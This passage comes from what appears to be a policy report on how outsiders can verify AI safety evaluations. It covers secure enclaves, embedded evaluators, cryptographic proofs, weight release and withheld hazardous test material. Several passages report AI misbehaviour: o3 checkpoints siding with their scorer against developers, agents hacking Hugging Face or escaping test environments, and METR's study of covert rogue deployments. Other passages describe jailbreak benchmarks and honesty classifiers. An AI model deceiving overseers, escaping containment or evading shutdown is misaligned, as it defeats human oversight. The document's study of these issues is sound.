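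An enclave also does not show that the company uploaded the same model it sells. Meta's customised entry on Chatbot Arena is a reason to check. The enclave could publish a hash of the weights, and the company's public servers could then prove that they run weights with the same hash. Participants at the AViD workshop thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic has promised a prototype that signs a model's outputs for this purpose.

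Finally, the people describing the pilots all took part in them. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. AVERI took no payment for the test and refuses money from the leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. Nobody outside the project has examined the setup. Readers would learn more from an independent security team's attempt to steal the questions than from another successful run.

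### Evaluators inside the company

Testing in an enclave shows only how a particular model responds to the questions it is given, and some problems arise earlier, in training. Apollo Research took saved copies from a training run of OpenAI's o3, trained them further on invented documents, and tested them. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early copy sided with the software that scored it, against its developers' wishes, 40% of the time, and a later copy did so 87% of the time. Apollo Research also argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

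Instead of using a secure enclave, a company can let an outsider read its confidential records and report only the conclusion, as Apollo Research proposes for training runs. The public then has to trust a person instead of a chip. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR access to its systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. They have company laptops, office space and the right to publish without approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that banks get whole teams and rotating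 staff. METR's staff will have to choose what to read, so if they don't mention something, they may just not have got to it.

OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is narrower, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Four organisations each examine an agreed topic. Apollo has six people there for four months, and Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to the terms quoted in the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the access,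 and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

The scope of an investigation can matter more than the investigators' access. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI looking into the Hugging Face incident and went through about 1,300 transcripts, but the terms of the investigation excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training.

Embedded evaluators see far more than an enclave test can show, including whether the company follows its own safety procedures. But they give up some secrecy, because someone who runs private questions on a company laptop with company tools has little protection against the company reading them. Outsiders also can't reproduce the evaluators' findings, and the company can decline to invite the evaluators back. An evaluator could use both methods, keeping its secret questions for the enclave and sending staff to study training and procedures.

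### Cryptographic proofs

The other way to avoid trusting the hardware is to use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a computation gave a particular answer without seeing its secret inputs. A company could publish a hash of its weights, run the model on an evaluator's question, and attach a proof that the model with that hash produced the answer. The evaluator would then know that nobody had swapped in a safer model or edited the reply, whatever chips the company used.

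The proof keeps the weights secret and lets others verify the result, but the company still runs the model, so it sees the held-out questions.

Producing a proof is also very slow. The researcher vimalakirti, who presented newer methods at the AViD workshop, says it takes more than 1,000 times as long as running the model. At that rate, a one-hour test would take about six weeks. The newer methods are ten times faster than the previous best, which might cut the six weeks to four days, but the demonstration used GPT-2.

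Secure multi-party computation, another branch of cryptography, would in principle hide both the weights and the questions. *Auditor in a box* traces it to a 1982 puzzle by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. The double-blind method uses a chip instead to hide the weights and questions.

Recomputation takes less computing power than a proof. The company logs its questions and answers, and a checker reruns a random sample on the same weights. If the company had altered 5% of the answers, a sample of 60 would include at least one altered answer about 95% of the time. Answers can also differ on a rerun when the company has altered nothing, because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes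 this problem. The checker would still need the weights, so a company that won't hand them over would have to let the checker work inside an enclave.

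## Requiring the release of model weights

Enclaves and proofs are complicated mainly because companies keep their weights secret. If the weights were public, a checker could rerun the model to test any answer without asking the company. Navaie wants AI safety researchers to release saved copies of their models before they publish. Legislators could go further and forbid official findings about any model that outsiders can't download.

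An evaluation body couldn't comply on its own with a rule requiring the release of model weights, because it seldom owns the models it tests. The rule would have to bind developers, or else stop evaluators from reporting on closed models. In the second case, governments would know least about the most capable systems. An evaluator can release on its own authority only the weights of models it trained itself or, if the licence allows, of open-weight models it has altered for a test.

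### What weights add to a chat interface

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that evaluators need more than a chat interface. With black-box access, an auditor can only send questions to a model and read the answers. With white-box access, the auditor also has the weights and can see the calculations inside the model, so they can attack it harder, study how it works and train it further. Casper and colleagues also ask for information about how the developer trained and deployed the model, which the weights don't contain.

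The most obvious benefit of releasing weights is that people can keep a fixed copy and repeat an old test years after the developer has withdrawn the model. Nobody can cut off access to that copy. The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* raises the risk of losing access for countries that depend on foreign models, and AISI's reported loss of access in September 2026 shows that richer countries face it too. But weights alone don't let anyone repeat the training, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

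Weights also let researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers can record them while the model gives honest and dishonest answers, train a small classifier to tell the two apart, and run it on new answers. The UN Panel describes a classifier of this kind and says that outsiders can assess it on a closed model only if the developer gives trusted evaluators deeper access. Such a classifier could help with models that behave better when they suspect a test, since their answers may not reveal the suspicion. It can still be wrong, because it learns from cases where researchers already knew which answers were honest.

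Finally, open weights let researchers test altered versions of a model. Many users fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own examples, and Tse and colleagues cite research showing that even harmless, commonly used data can weaken its safety training. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, adds in *Beyond the binary* that standard tests often miss the change. A good safety result for the original model may therefore not hold for the versions people use, and evaluators can find out only by making such versions themselves. Researchers also fine-tuned an open model to measure how much leaked questions raise a score.

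*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box access works on any kind of AI system, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and lets evaluators measure how the system behaves in practice. This last advantage matters because commercial products add filters, tools and hidden instructions to the model, so someone who tests only the weights may find a failure that no customer could trigger. Evaluators need to query the product to learn what its users will encounter, but they also need the weights to learn what a determined person could get out of the model.

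Evaluators can get part of the benefit of released weights without requiring their release. If they run an open-weight model through the same tasks and code as the closed ones, outsiders with access to the tasks can rerun the open model and compare scores. Matching scores would suggest that the test software and computing setup work as described, while a mismatch could expose a fault like the memory limits that distorted Terminal-Bench scores. The comparison can't show whether the evaluator ran the closed model properly, but it takes little extra work, and evaluators such as AISI already test open-weight models.

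### What a duty to release "the model" would have to specify

A law requiring developers to release "the model" would let them decide which parts to publish. White and colleagues list the parts in their Model Openness Framework and sort them into three classes. Class III, the least complete, is an "open model". Class II adds the tools for running and testing it, and Class I adds what other scientists need to repeat the work.

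The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, adopted a definition of open-source AI in 2024. The aim is for people to be able to use, study, modify and share a system. Volunteers who helped to draft it turned the framework's list into a *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems*, which differs from the framework in ways that matter to evaluators:

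| Component | Class that first requires it | OSI checklist | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and final weights | III | Required | Run, inspect and alter the model |
| Evaluation results | III | Optional | See what the developer says about performance |
| Code for running the model | II | Required | Run the model as the developer did |
| Training code | II | Required | Study how the developer trained the model |
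| Evaluation code and data | II | Optional | Rerun the developer's own tests |
| Training data | I | Required, though a sufficiently detailed description can replace the data | Search for leaked test questions |
| Weights saved during training | I | Not listed separately | Find out when a behaviour appeared |

The OSI's checklist makes the evaluation code and data optional, which is sensible for a definition meant to protect people who build on a model. But checking test results requires both, and a legislator who borrowed the definition for that purpose would get the training code without the tests. Class II has the opposite weakness, because outsiders can rerun the tests but can't search the training data for the test questions. A rule for evaluators would do better to name the components it requires than to demand "open source".

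The checklist comes with a warning that it is not an operating manual for judging AI systems, partly because it doesn't settle when a description of the training data is detailed enough to replace the data. The answer also has legal consequences, since the EU exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

White and colleagues treat weights as data, which software licences don't properly cover, so they prefer an open data licence for them. A model doesn't qualify for a class if any required component has a restrictive licence. The exception is training data, which Class I accepts under any licence or none. This is a large concession, but few developers own all the text they train on, so a stricter rule would probably leave Class I almost empty. Developers classify their own models, and although other people can file disputes, a government that wanted to enforce the classes would have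 to pay someone to check them.

Apertus shows how much a public research body can release. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They published the weights of two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training code, checkpoints, evaluation software and scripts for preparing the training data. Because they trained it only on openly available data, outsiders can search the sources for benchmark questions, at least while those sources stay online.

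Apertus's developers reported that it came close to the best fully open models on tests in many languages, and that it matched or beat some models released with weights alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert synthesis for governments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists it among its examples of general-purpose AI. However, Apertus does not rival the leading models. Its larger version has less than a tenth as many parameters as GLM-5.1, the open-weight model that Pour Demain ran in an enclave, although parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability. Governments worry about more capable models, which outsiders cannot study as thoroughly.

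### The case against release

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't withdraw them afterward, because copies remain on other people's machines. Waiting keeps both options available, which is most valuable when nobody yet knows what the model can do.

A developer that releases a model's weights also can no longer see how people use it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice abuse, ban the user and fix a fault for everyone at once. After release, a fix helps only those who install it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the November supplement to the AI Safety Report, reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

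People with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues consider the techniques for preventing this immature, although leaving harmful material out of the training data seems to hold up better than trying to remove the knowledge later. Licences offer little protection. CFG cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

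Tse and colleagues note that running and altering the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which limits this danger mostly to well-resourced attackers. That limit may not last long, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the leading models by a year or less, according to its *Open-weight models*.

Official scientific panels recognize both benefits and risks in releasing model weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open-weight models bring significant research and commercial benefits, especially to people with fewer resources, but nobody can recall them, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use them where no one is monitoring. The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* credits open-source AI with permitting "external oversight and auditability", but warns that nobody can retract a released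 model and notes that researchers consistently call for safety evaluations before publication.

The UN Panel's passage is imprecise about what openness includes. Under the heading of open-source AI, it discusses Llama and DeepSeek, whose developers released weights but not the full training data, and it credits all such systems with "structural transparency". Yet a table in the same document lists open-weight models as ones that outsiders can adapt but not reproduce. The praise for auditability therefore fits Apertus much better than Llama. The agreement between the panels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

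### How far open-weight models lag behind

The case for keeping weights secret depends partly on how soon someone else will release an equally capable model. Epoch AI, AISI and CAISSI (then called CAISI) have all measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, as has *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
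|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | An index of roughly 40 benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | About 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
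| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. It counted the leading model as clearly better if that model scored higher in more than 95% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. This test makes it fairly easy for an open-weight model to count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

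Even six months may be too short. Epoch says that companies don't always release their best closed models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune harder to the public ones. The lags on public and private benchmarks in the LessWrong analysis fit that explanation, though the private benchmarks may also test different skills. Whether the lag is growing or shrinking also depends on the benchmarks. Epoch's overall lag has grown slightly from an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, while AISI found that the lag in cyber ability had shrunk.

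On any of these measures, keeping a leading model's weights secret delays public access to similar abilities by months rather than years. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

### The test of marginal risk

Supporters of open weights often reply that criminals already have search engines, older models and skilled accomplices. They would judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools allow. Tse and colleagues weigh the benefits of openness against marginal risk at each stage of their framework. Applying this test means asking what an attacker could do before the release, what the new model adds, and how well existing defences would cope with the difference.

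Software makers sometimes publish a security fix before sending it to users. Skilled attackers could already study such a fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who didn't have it. Closed models can speed up that work, but their developers can watch for it and refuse. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The main effects of releasing the weights are therefore to make these attacks cheaper and to remove the developer's monitoring. The obvious defence is to send fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

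This evidence shows what the model can do, but not how many criminals have used it this way. Defenders can also use the model. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face is a technology company with expert staff, so its experience is weak evidence of what hospitals could do.

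Evaluators can roughly estimate marginal risk from the lag between open and closed models. Suppose releasing a model's weights would lead to ten more successful break-ins a month than keeping the model on the developer's servers, and another company will release an equally capable model in six months. The release then adds about 60 break-ins. If nobody else would release one for two years, it adds about 240.

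A serious weakness of this reasoning is that each developer can point to the others and call its own contribution small, even though together they make dangerous abilities public much sooner than if they had all waited. The baseline also rises with every release, so a second model with GLM-5.3's abilities would pass the test easily even if the first should have failed. A regulator could correct for this by comparing new models with what was available on a fixed date, or by counting the combined effect of a year's releases.

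### Release by default for publicly funded models

A government could require any model built with public money to be open unless someone shows a good reason to keep it closed. Taxpayers have paid for it, the funder can write the condition into the grant, and a university usually has less to lose than a company from showing how it trained a model. Apertus shows that the policy is practical, and the Horizon 2020 formula for research data would apply to models with little change.

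The best objection is that a model's funding source doesn't show what the model can do. A default of release also puts the burden on whoever suspects danger, and nobody can reverse a mistaken release. The danger is small for now because publicly funded models are well behind the leading ones, but it would grow if governments built much larger models. The default would need exceptions for models trained on hazardous biological data and for models that evaluators have deliberately made less safe to test the worst case.

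The policy would also cover few of the models that evaluators report on. According to the UN Panel, 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from private companies. The policy would help researchers who study training and contamination far more than anyone trying to check an official finding about a commercial model.

### Release tied to demonstrated safety

CFG proposes tiers of release, in which developers may release a model more openly the more convincingly they show that it is safe. National AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and document the tests. Most models could stay fully open. Models that exceeded a threshold but were still useful to science would go only to verified researchers, under rules like those of medical databases such as UK Biobank. CFG accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

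Tse and colleagues propose stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can add protections after release, so the same dangerous ability is more likely to cause harm in an open model. Their advice deserves some attention because Z.AI, which releases open weights, helped to write it. But it came out in November 2026, after Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks even with its safeguards in place, so an attacker wouldn't need to remove them.

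The word "demonstrated" in CFG's proposal sets a standard that is hard to meet. A test covers the model as the developer submits it, but after release other people will alter it in more ways than any evaluator can test. Testing the most likely alterations would be much better than testing only the original, but it couldn't show that every later version was safe.

A tier also restrains only the developers who accept it. CFG notes that Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek released an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, as CFG partly concedes, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Still, if one country's rules keep a model closed and a developer elsewhere releases the weights of a similar one, the rules have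 delayed the release of such a model by perhaps half a year.

Under a tiered system, an evaluation institute's test result would decide whether a company could release its product. A company that failed would want to see the questions, the answer key and the transcripts. Secret tests with unaudited error rates, like the original FrontierMath, would be a poor basis for that decision.

### Research access without release

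Developers could instead let researchers download or use the weights without publishing them. CFG suggests downloads for verified researchers, and sandboxes in which researchers experiment on a model without holding its weights. Enclaves and embedded evaluators are other ways to give this kind of limited access. A well-equipped sandbox could let researchers read activations and test altered versions of the model, which covers most of what Casper and colleagues want, and the developer could still cut off anyone who misused it.

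That power to cut people off is also the main objection. A developer that chooses who gets access can favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it, and can end access when a result is unwelcome. Outsiders who doubt a finding about a model have to apply to the model's developer. Researchers from poorer institutions and countries, who gain the most from open weights, are likely to have the most trouble getting approved. A single leak of the weights from a verified download would have the same effect as a public release.

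A government could meet much of this objection by making developers deposit a frozen copy of every model that appears in an official report. An independent custodian would hold the copy for a fixed number of years, and a committee that the developer doesn't control would decide who could run tests on it. Outsiders could then repeat an old test after the developer had withdrawn the model. But storing several companies' weights in one place would make the custodian a target for thieves and foreign governments, and few public bodies have security good enough to protect the weights.

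## Withholding hazardous test material and findings

Evaluators who keep questions secret so that developers can't train on them can publish the questions after retiring them. That doesn't work for tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because the questions are still dangerous after the test ends. An outsider checking such a test needs much of the material that an attacker would want.

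### How test material can help an attacker

The test questions are usually the least hazardous material, although a good set shows which steps experts consider difficult. The answer key is more hazardous because specialists have already checked it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices who used language models for computer-based biology tasks with both harmless and dangerous uses. The novices often performed at expert level or above, and the models' safeguards did little to stop them. The paper also reports that refusing to answer was often less effective than giving plausible but wrong information. A would-be attacker who gets a wrong answer may not discover the mistake until an experiment fails, but a published answer key, or a transcript with each answer marked, would reveal it immediately.

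Publishing a description of a flaw is dangerous when nobody can fix it. Security researchers normally report a software flaw to its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. Evaluators can do the same with a closed model, but a published method for defeating an open-weight model's safeguards will keep working on every copy already downloaded.

Scores are much safer to publish than test material. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reported that a pre-release model beat every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge while the developer's biological filters were off, and that the model was about level with other leading models on a protein-design task. Governments need to know these results, which give an attacker no instructions. Scores become more sensitive when they show which downloadable model most readily helps with a particular crime.

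Withholding hazardous material may only delay access to the capability it would enable. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that leading models may increasingly be able to imitate restricted biological tools by drawing on public papers, documentation, open-source software and benchmark datasets. If the Forum is right, publishing a benchmark could help rebuild a tool that its makers had restricted.

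### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

The consortium MLCommons has explained its choices about secrecy in more detail than most. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. When they rewrote the prompts using known jailbreak methods, which are meant to get past a model's safeguards, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

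| | What MLCommons publishes | What it keeps for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and its change under attack, and averages over all eight models for each kind of harm and each category of attack | Each model's results for each kind of harm and category of attack |
| Attacks | A classification of jailbreak methods | The specific methods it used, the rewritten prompts and the code |
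| Scoring | The scoring rubric, the rules for calling an answer unsafe, the stages of the automated judge and its error rates | The models inside the judge, their prompts and the thresholds |
| Records | Summary figures | The models' answers, human labels and scoring records |

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the attacks. Publishing exact prompts and templates would make misuse easier, and the more material is public, the harder it is to show that a model wasn't trained on it. They keep the judge's workings secret mostly to protect test quality, since developers could otherwise tune their models to score well with it. Under their policy, companies should learn what kind of failure occurred and which safety property it affected, but not receive the test prompts. Another benchmark, JailbreakBench, requires people to release their attack prompts when they submit results,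 so anyone can rerun the attacks and any developer can train against them.

MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically cause. It asked, among other things, whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials, and whether the content has any lawful use. It doesn't expect ever to publish individual models' results for the category covering weapons that kill indiscriminately. It gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny, but child-safety experts said that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish those later.

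For now, MLCommons withholds these detailed results for every kind of harm. Maple and colleagues say this is because the measurements aren't good enough yet, not because of security. MLCommons can't give the results a proper margin of error, since each category has only 24 original prompts and the automated judge labels answers safe or unsafe without a confidence score.

They also report that the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. Anyone can compare these rates with the main result. If *u* is the true share of unsafe answers, the judge should flag this share of all answers:

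flagged share = 0.836*u* + 0.379(1 − *u*)

With these error rates, the judge would flag 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe (*u* = 0). But the reported figure under attack is only 18.65%, so the error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. This may be because the 859 answers used to measure the judge's errors included far more borderline cases than the benchmark did. Nine people labelled the first 40 of those answers and one person labelled the rest.

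Outsiders can find this problem because MLCommons published the error rates, but they can't solve it without the labelled answers. They can also see that three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, but they can't determine why. Maple and colleagues suggest that those models may have recognised the attacks or misunderstood the rewritten prompts, or that the judge may have misread the answers. An authorised reviewer with the transcripts could probably work out which explanation is right.

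### DualChem

Scale AI published a general description of DualChem, its 600-question chemistry benchmark, and summary results for about 30 models, but it withheld the question data. According to FedScoop, models scored about 50% on average, and the best scored about 67%.

FedScoop also reports a finding about safeguards that may matter more than the scores. Models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The finding depends on the experts' ratings. If two chemists often disagree about which questions are dangerous, a model's disagreement with them is weak evidence about its safeguards. Scale could publish how often its experts agreed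 without revealing any questions.

The accuracy figures also need a comparison. A model that answers 67% of the questions correctly might help a novice a great deal, or hardly at all if the answers are easy to find in a textbook. Measuring that help, which evaluators call uplift, means comparing people who have the model with people who don't. A CAISSI draft on how to do this, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.) The draft would be a good place to say what evaluators should disclose about secret tests. The centre, then called CAISI, had asked in its list of research questions how releasing benchmarks publicly helps or limits later testing.

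If Scale keeps its questions secret only to stop models from seeing them in advance, it can publish them once it retires them. If some questions would also help a poisoner, it should never publish those, and outsiders will need another way to check them. Both reasons probably apply, since Sehwag describes processes that could make good or bad materials. Scale should therefore say which reason applies to which questions.

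### The figures on AI tools for biology

Sometimes the hazard is a whole tool, and even a list of dangerous tools is sensitive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three figures on AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins:

- 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential.
- 61.5% of those high-risk tools were fully open source.
- Only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard.

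The 23% and 61.5% come from the Global Risk Index, a joint project of the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team found 1,131 tools, shortlisted 367 that might have leading abilities, and assessed 57. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the starting number as 1,107. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that the team rated 13 of the 57 "Red", its highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber". The 23% is therefore 13 of 57 tools, and the 61.5% is eight of those 13. If one of the eight had been closed, the second figure would have been about 54%.

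The 23% doesn't show how common dangerous tools are in biology, because the team chose the 57 tools partly to cover a range of abilities relevant to misuse. Some of the 61.5% is a product of the scoring, because the rating takes account of availability as well as ability, which makes an open tool more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable restricted one. The review reports another result from the index that avoids this problem. The team found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and how accessible it was, meaning that developers didn't restrict the more dangerous tools any more than the others.

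The 3% comes from a different study and amounts to about 11 of 375 tools. The source is probably Epoch AI's survey of biology models, since Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes a dataset of more than 360 models. The newer database in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* has 1,196, so the 3% describes a small and rather old part of the field. It also doesn't show how many of the 375 tools needed a safeguard, since many biology models are of little use to an attacker.

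*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index's public account doesn't name the tools it assessed. Withholding the names is reasonable, because nobody can recall a tool after its release, as Zakaria notes, and naming the eight open ones would give attackers a shortlist. But without the names, outside biologists can't judge whether the ratings are fair. RAND plans to replace the index with an observatory that publishes summaries and keeps detailed assessments for trusted governments, which would still leave out independent scientists. RAND could ask a few of them to rate a sample of the tools in confidence, then publish how often their ratings agreed with its own.

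### When security is an excuse

Readers can't tell whether a redaction in a report hides instructions for making a weapon or a badly written answer key. The evaluation body usually decides what is too dangerous to publish, and it has an interest in concealing poor methods and results that embarrass its government or funder. Nobody can count how often this happens, because successful concealment leaves little trace. But FrontierMath's mistakes lasted a year and a half under secrecy that had nothing to do with security, and a body that can cite a weapons risk will face even fewer questions.

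Navaie's scheme of either releasing material or explaining why it is withheld, with an independent reviewer and a date for reconsidering the decision, would also help here. However, hazardous material needs some extra care.

The body should give a reason for each item it withholds, and should make clear whether that reason is danger, test quality, unreliable measurements or other people's secrets. Several of Zakaria's slides are stamped "not cleared for public release" in a file prepared for publication. One shows how many tools each search found, and another recommends monitoring trends and coordinating internationally. Nothing on them looks dangerous, so the stamps are probably left over from a draft, but readers can't confirm this because no reason is given. MLCommons does much better, because readers can see that it withholds its prompts because of misuse and overfitting, and its detailed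 results because of measurement error.

Outside experts with security clearance should check what the body withholds. They need to judge separately whether release would help an attacker and whether the test is sound, and they should be free to publish their answers without the hazardous details. A government institute could borrow reviewers from an allied country's institute. MLCommons says that authorised auditors and researchers can see its full evidence, but the only review it reports so far is one member organisation's examination of the attack code. That review is a useful check on the software, but it won't satisfy sceptics because the reviewer belongs to the consortium.

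Each redaction also needs a date for reconsideration. If the questions are dangerous, a missed deadline should never lead to automatic publication, which nobody can reverse. Instead, the body should have to make a new decision and explain it publicly. MLCommons promises to revisit its choices for version 1.1, but if that version is delayed, the review will be too. MLCommons has already become more open once. It says it kept the tested models anonymous in version 0.5 but named all eight in version 1.0.

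Evaluators should publish everything harmless from the start, including the number of runs, whether the safeguards were on, how they scored the answers, how often the human experts agreed and how often an automated judge was wrong. MLCommons published embarrassing error rates in the jailbreak report, which let readers see that its figures are inconsistent.

An evaluator can also publish stand-in questions with the same format and difficulty but about harmless chemistry or biology. Outsiders could run these through the evaluation code and check the marking. MLCommons does something similar with AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, dividing more than 24,000 prompts in each language between a public practice set and a private official set. Stand-ins can reveal bugs in the software but not wrong answers in the secret answer key, so reviewers still need to see the key.

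## Trade secrets and contracts that limit what evaluators publish

Evaluators withhold some material because it is dangerous, but much more because it belongs to the company they are testing. The company shares this material only after they sign a contract, which usually determines what they may publish.

### What companies protect, and the legal tools they use

A developer's weights are usually its most valuable secret, since anyone with a copy has the finished model without paying to train it. Developers also guard their training data and methods, the hidden instructions (system prompts) that steer their products, and results from models they have not released. Those results can show rivals what will soon be possible, but outsiders need them too. Holz argues in the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?* that the most important findings about leading models are also the hardest to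 verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what happened.

In both the EU and the United States, information counts as a trade secret if it is not generally known, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Because of the last condition, a company that gives its logs to an outsider without a promise of secrecy could lose legal protection for them, so even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide will ask evaluators to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

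Trade secret law generally lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, but companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to reverse-engineer a model or bypass its safeguards. Evaluators often need to do these things, so a researcher who has no agreement with the company can lose an account or risk a lawsuit for running a test. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a 2024 workshop organised by Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence wanted "safe harbors", meaning legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith.

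Companies can also ask for prepublication review, in which the evaluator sends them its report before publishing it. The company may correct the report, cut material from it or, under the strictest terms, block publication.

### Who decided what METR could print

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a good case to examine because METR explained the terms. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The work went in this order:

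1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its own non-public facts METR could disclose. It could remove or anonymise any of them. Until it had approved something, it could also leave the project without any public notice.
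4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment but not veto, and METR made minor edits for accuracy.

METR therefore controlled its conclusions, although the companies controlled the confidential facts. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. This finding was unflattering to the companies, and some of METR's earlier agreements would have let them review such a report and refuse to approve it.

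Control over facts still matters. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Leaving out such claims is normal caution, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a government deciding which company to inspect first would want to know which looked worst.

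The right to withdraw without disclosure is probably the worst of these terms, because readers can't tell whether other companies took part and withdrew. Suppose an evaluator assesses ten companies and finds a serious problem at four, and two of those four withdraw. The published results then show a serious problem at two of eight companies, or 25%, when the true rate is 40%.

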